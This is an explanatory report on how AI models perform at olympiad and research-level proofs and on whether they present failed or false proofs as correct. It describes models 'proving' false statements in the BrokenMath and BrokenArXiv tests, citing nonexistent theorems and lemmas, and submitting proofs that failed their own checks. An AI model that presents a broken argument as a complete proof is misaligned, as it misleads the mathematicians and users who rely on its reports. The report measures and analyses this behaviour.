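| IMO 2026, Claude Opus 5 | At most 256,000 tokens per proof | Three AI models, plus human experts for six proofs | 42 |

Nemotron's developers used hundreds of times as many tokens (words or parts of words) as six proofs by Opus 5 could contain, so the 12-point gap understates the difference in token efficiency. Easier problems are unlikely to explain the perfect scores, because the gold cutoff fell from 35 points in 2025 to 29 in 2026, which suggests that people found the later contest harder.

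These differences make it unwise to calculate a rate of progress from the table. The broader conclusion still holds, because different graders found near-perfect or gold-level work on several new contests. The March 2025 scores remain good evidence about the models available then, but they are no longer evidence of a general limit on language models.

### What this means for formal checkers

At olympiad level, the later results count against Floris van Doorn's view that complicated mathematical reasoning needs a trusted verifier. Deep Think and Opus 5 both worked out their proofs in ordinary language, and Opus 5 did so without tools.

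High scores do little to weaken Joseph Myers's argument, which was about checking proofs. Olympiad graders have known solutions and a marking scheme, which someone checking a long AI proof of an unsolved problem lacks. Riehl had a similar concern about research. In her experience, chatbots were usually right on standard topics but subtly wrong at the edge of current knowledge, and she wanted AI-generated proofs in a form that a program could verify.

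In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs for several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, translated them into Lean, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). This division of labor suits Myers's purpose well because one model can look for a proof in ordinary language without people having to trust it or check every line themselves.

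Lean can verify that a proof is correct, but not that it is new or important. Erdős Problem 397 turned out to be a question from China's 2012 selection test for the IMO. Problem 728 was open but minor, and was solved with known methods.

A formal proof can also correctly prove the wrong statement if the translation into Lean changes the problem. To guard against this, *Magenta* (2026), a system that combines ordinary reasoning with Lean, added a separate judge for the 2026 IMO. After Lean accepted a proof, the judge compared it with the original problem and the written solution, and rejected it if the statements differed or part of the argument was missing. Someone still has to check that the formal statement is the intended one, but that is usually far less work than checking a long proof.

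## Whether models still present false proofs as correct

A high score shows how often a model solves problems, but not how often it presents a failed proof as correct. Suppose one model solves 95 of 100 problems but presents all 100 answers as complete proofs. It bluffs on all five failures. A second model that solves only 50 of the same problems, but reports that it has no proof for the rest, never bluffs.

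Testing the claim in "Proof or Bluff" therefore requires the share of failed attempts that a model presents as complete, which was 100% for the six original models. Users may care more about the share of claimed proofs that are wrong. That share was close to 100% for the original six but is only 5% for the hypothetical high scorer. Greater ability lowers it even if a model still presents every failed attempt as complete.

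The 2026 olympiads provide little evidence on whether models still present false proofs as correct, because the best models hardly ever failed. All 24 of Claude Opus 5's IMO proofs were accepted, so there were no failures to examine. Better evidence comes from harder problems and from asking models to prove false statements, since any proof they give must be wrong.

Such tests can measure three different skills: reporting that no proof was found, pointing out that the statement to be proved is false, and finding the flaw in a written argument. A model may be good at finding flaws and still present its own broken proof as finished.

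### Problem 6 at the 2025 IMO

OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's gold-level systems both scored zero on Problem 6, and Davis and Marcus asked whether either had admitted that it was stuck. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that OpenAI's system had responded with "no answer" instead of making up a solution, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math breakthrough might also mean AI is getting better at knowing*. Brown also said that a Stanford mathematics professor had been asking him for about a year to try the same hard problem on each new reasoning model. The earlier models all gave wrong solutions, but the new one recognized that it couldn't solve the problem.

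In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), Alexander Wei said this awareness was one of the early signs of progress his team saw. His colleague Sheryl Hsu said GPT-5 did not include the new techniques.

DeepMind's description of its system, quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, doesn't specify what the system submitted for Problem 6. A score of zero could mean a blank page or a false proof. OpenAI's two examples are encouraging, but its researchers chose them, and two are too few to show how often the model reports its failures.

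### Proofs of false statements

Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, who co-wrote "Proof or Bluff", also built a much larger test, *BrokenMath* (2025), which asked ten models to prove false statements. Any response that claims to prove one is a bluff, so a grader doesn't need to check the argument line by line.

The team started with more than 600 problems from 2025 contests. GPT-5-mini used each problem's solution to turn it into a plausible but false statement. An IMO medalist then refined the wording and discarded statements that were meaningless or too obviously false, which left 504.

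Problem 2 of the 2025 USAMO, for example, asks for a proof that a certain kind of polynomial has a nonreal root, while the altered version asks for a proof that all its roots are real. The polynomial x² + 1 is a counterexample to the altered version when the problem's parameter k is 1. It meets the problem's conditions because no real polynomial of degree 1 divides it, and both its roots are nonreal.

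Three runs of GPT-5-mini voted on whether each response was an attempt to prove the false statement, behavior the paper calls sycophancy. Their verdicts matched human labels on 95% of a sample of 250 responses. GPT-5 had the lowest sycophancy rate, at 29.0%, and DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest, at 70.2%. The rate was 37.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 46.6% for o4-mini.

More capable models generally did better, but ability was only part of the explanation. GPT-5 "proved" the false versions of 47.7% of the proof problems that it couldn't solve in their original form, and of 21.5% of those that it could.

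Deference to the user doesn't fully explain the results either. In one experiment, Petrov and colleagues edited the conversation so that the false theorem appeared to be the model's own idea, and sycophancy rates rose by up to 15.6 percentage points.

Telling the models to check the statement first helped, and cut DeepSeek-V3.1's rate by about 34 points. Most of the improvement came from responses that avoided a false proof by solving the original problem, without telling users that what they had asked for was impossible.

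*Beyond Benchmarks* describes BrokenArXiv, MathArena's 2026 follow-up, which contains 87 false statements based on the abstracts of recent research papers. A statement might reverse an implication, for example, or restate a conjecture that the paper had disproved. A model passes if it identifies the statement as false or admits that it can't prove it, so the score combines two of the three skills. The table below gives each model's failure rate and its score on the 2026 USAMO.

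| Model | USAMO 2026 (%) | False research statements it claimed to prove (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.2 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2 | 62.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4 | 83.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.7 | 85.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 51.2 | 86.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0 | 95.5 |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 44.6 | 90.8 |

GPT-5.4 wrote nearly perfect olympiad proofs but still claimed to prove most of the false statements. GPT-5.5 scored only 3 points higher on the olympiad, but its failure rate on false statements was 34 points lower. Olympiad scores are a poor guide to how a model will handle a statement it can't prove.

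GPT-5.5's 28.3% on research statements is close to GPT-5's 29.0% on BrokenMath, but the research statements are harder, so the similar figures don't rule out progress between the two models. Neither test measures how often models present false proofs of true statements as correct, which is the behavior "Proof or Bluff" observed.

### Failed proofs of research problems

The second First Proof test, in June 2026, provides some evidence on that question. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested four publicly available systems on ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not yet published. One system was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own. The other three were harnesses, programs that call one or more models many times to draft, check and revise an answer.

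Two or three paid experts graded each solution without knowing which system had written it. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. A revision counted as minor only if it was so routine that nobody would need to review it afterwards.

Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* put the number at six or seven because some solutions were borderline. Of the 39 solutions, 17 passed and 22 failed. In their summaries of the failed solutions, the editors mention five that admitted a gap.

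| System | Passed | Failed | Failures with an admitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 1 | 9 | 3 |

That leaves 17 failures, or 77%, without a recorded admission. The true share of bluffs may be lower, since the editors were judging the mathematics and may not have mentioned every admission. But a technical fault caused Momus's software to insert disclaimers into some of its answers, so the model may not have written all three of its admissions.

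ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's failures resemble those of March 2025. On Problem 4, it quoted a theorem almost identical to the one it had to prove and attributed it to a real paper by Larry Guth, who had contributed the problem. The paper contains no such theorem. Gemini 2.5 Pro had similarly used an invented lemma on the USAMO.

On Problem 5, ChatGPT claimed a complete proof but misquoted a published result. The result holds "almost everywhere", which allows a negligible set of exceptions, but the proof needed it to hold everywhere. The editors noted that a non-expert would have trouble finding this error.

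OpenAI had supplied the prompt, which told the model "do not return until a complete proof is achieved". Like the USAMO prompt, it discouraged the model from admitting failure. The test therefore shows how ChatGPT responded when told to produce a proof, and a prompt that invited it to admit failure might have led to fewer false proofs presented as correct.

Readers couldn't judge the solutions by how thorough they looked. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* that referees noticed some solutions gave plenty of citations for routine steps but less detail for the hardest ones. Abouzaid said one of the main findings was how hard the solutions were to check.

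### What automated checks miss

The harnesses were supposed to catch such errors before a person saw them. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) describes ProofCouncil, in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reviewed and improved ChatGPT's answers. ProofCouncil passed one more problem than ChatGPT alone, and might have passed another if repeated errors from OpenAI's servers hadn't stopped it from answering Problem 6. It cost $3,186 to run, compared with $117 for ChatGPT.

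UCLA's harness, which also used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, cost $4,799 and passed the same five problems as ChatGPT alone. The two systems failed in a similar way on Problem 3, which involves independent events that each have probability p, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The task is to find every p for which, whatever the weights, the events that occur have a total weight of at least p with probability at least p.

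Both systems tried to reduce the problem to the case of equal weights. Each relied on a lemma that it attributed to published work, but the cited works don't contain it. The referees found a counterexample to the UCLA version. A checker built on the same model that wrote the proof may well miss the same errors.

Harnesses can also make a model less likely to admit failure. Scientific American reported that a basic language model may respond to an unsolved problem by calling it too hard, and that developers use other models to push it to keep trying. That persistence can produce a correct proof, but it can also replace an honest refusal with a false proof. But ProofCouncil spent $951 on Problem 4, more than any system spent on any other problem, and still stated clearly that it had not proved the main result.

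Petrov and colleagues measured how much self-checking helped on BrokenMath. When Alibaba's Qwen3-235B wrote four responses and chose the best, its rate of sycophancy fell by 8.6 points. The rate would have fallen further if the model hadn't often chosen a false proof over an honest response. Repeated checking and revision worked better for the smaller Qwen3-4B, reducing its rate from 55.6% to 43.1%.

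The researchers also asked both Qwen models to write 16 responses to each problem and state their confidence in each one. Choosing the response with the highest confidence barely helped either model. Choosing the one with the lowest confidence improved Qwen3-235B's result by 6.4 points but barely helped the other model, so Qwen3-235B's stated confidence was of little use for deciding which responses to trust.

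A system may detect a problem with a proof without reporting it. Nvidia's Nemotron system, described in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, checks each proof 64 times. It accepts a proof only if at least 60 of those checks produce a usable verdict and every verdict is favorable. If no proof passes after eight rounds, the system submits its highest-ranked one anyway. That makes sense at an olympiad, where a wrong proof scores no worse than a blank page. A researcher using the system would want to know that the proof had failed its checks.

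Formal proof checkers make failed proofs much easier to detect. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) tested an AI agent that had to write its proofs in Lean. The agent resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems. For the other 344, it had no proof that Lean would accept, so it couldn't present a flawed argument as a complete proof.

### When a wrong answer costs points

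In its third test, in October 2026, First Proof introduced negative scores so that giving no answer would be better than giving a wrong one (First Proof, 2026). Scores for correctness ran from −1 to 1, and a missing answer scored 0. If a correct proof scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1, submitting an answer raises the expected score only when the answer is more likely than not to be right. Olympiad rules don't penalize wrong answers, so they give systems no reason to withhold a doubtful proof.

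Anthropic's entry, Siege, used Claude Opus 5.5. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that it declined to answer five of the ten problems and got three of the other five right. So at most two of its seven failures (29%) were bluffs. The sample is small, but this is the best evidence here that a current system can often withhold an answer when it doesn't have a proof.

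OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered all ten problems and got seven right. ProofCouncil, which by then used Astra as one of its base models, also answered all ten and got nine right. A user who wanted as many correct proofs as possible would choose ProofCouncil over Siege. Siege's caution may have reduced its number of correct answers, since at least one other system solved each problem it left unanswered.

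Developers' announcements of new results are much less informative about bluffing because they usually leave out the failures. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) quotes Terence Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not."

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results on open problems, chosen from about 4,000 that it had given its model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that by 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14. The withdrawal rate is low, but it covers only the work that OpenAI chose to publish. To calculate how often the model presented false proofs as correct, one would need to know how many of the other 3,600 or so attempts ended in a false proof and how many ended with the model reporting that it had failed.
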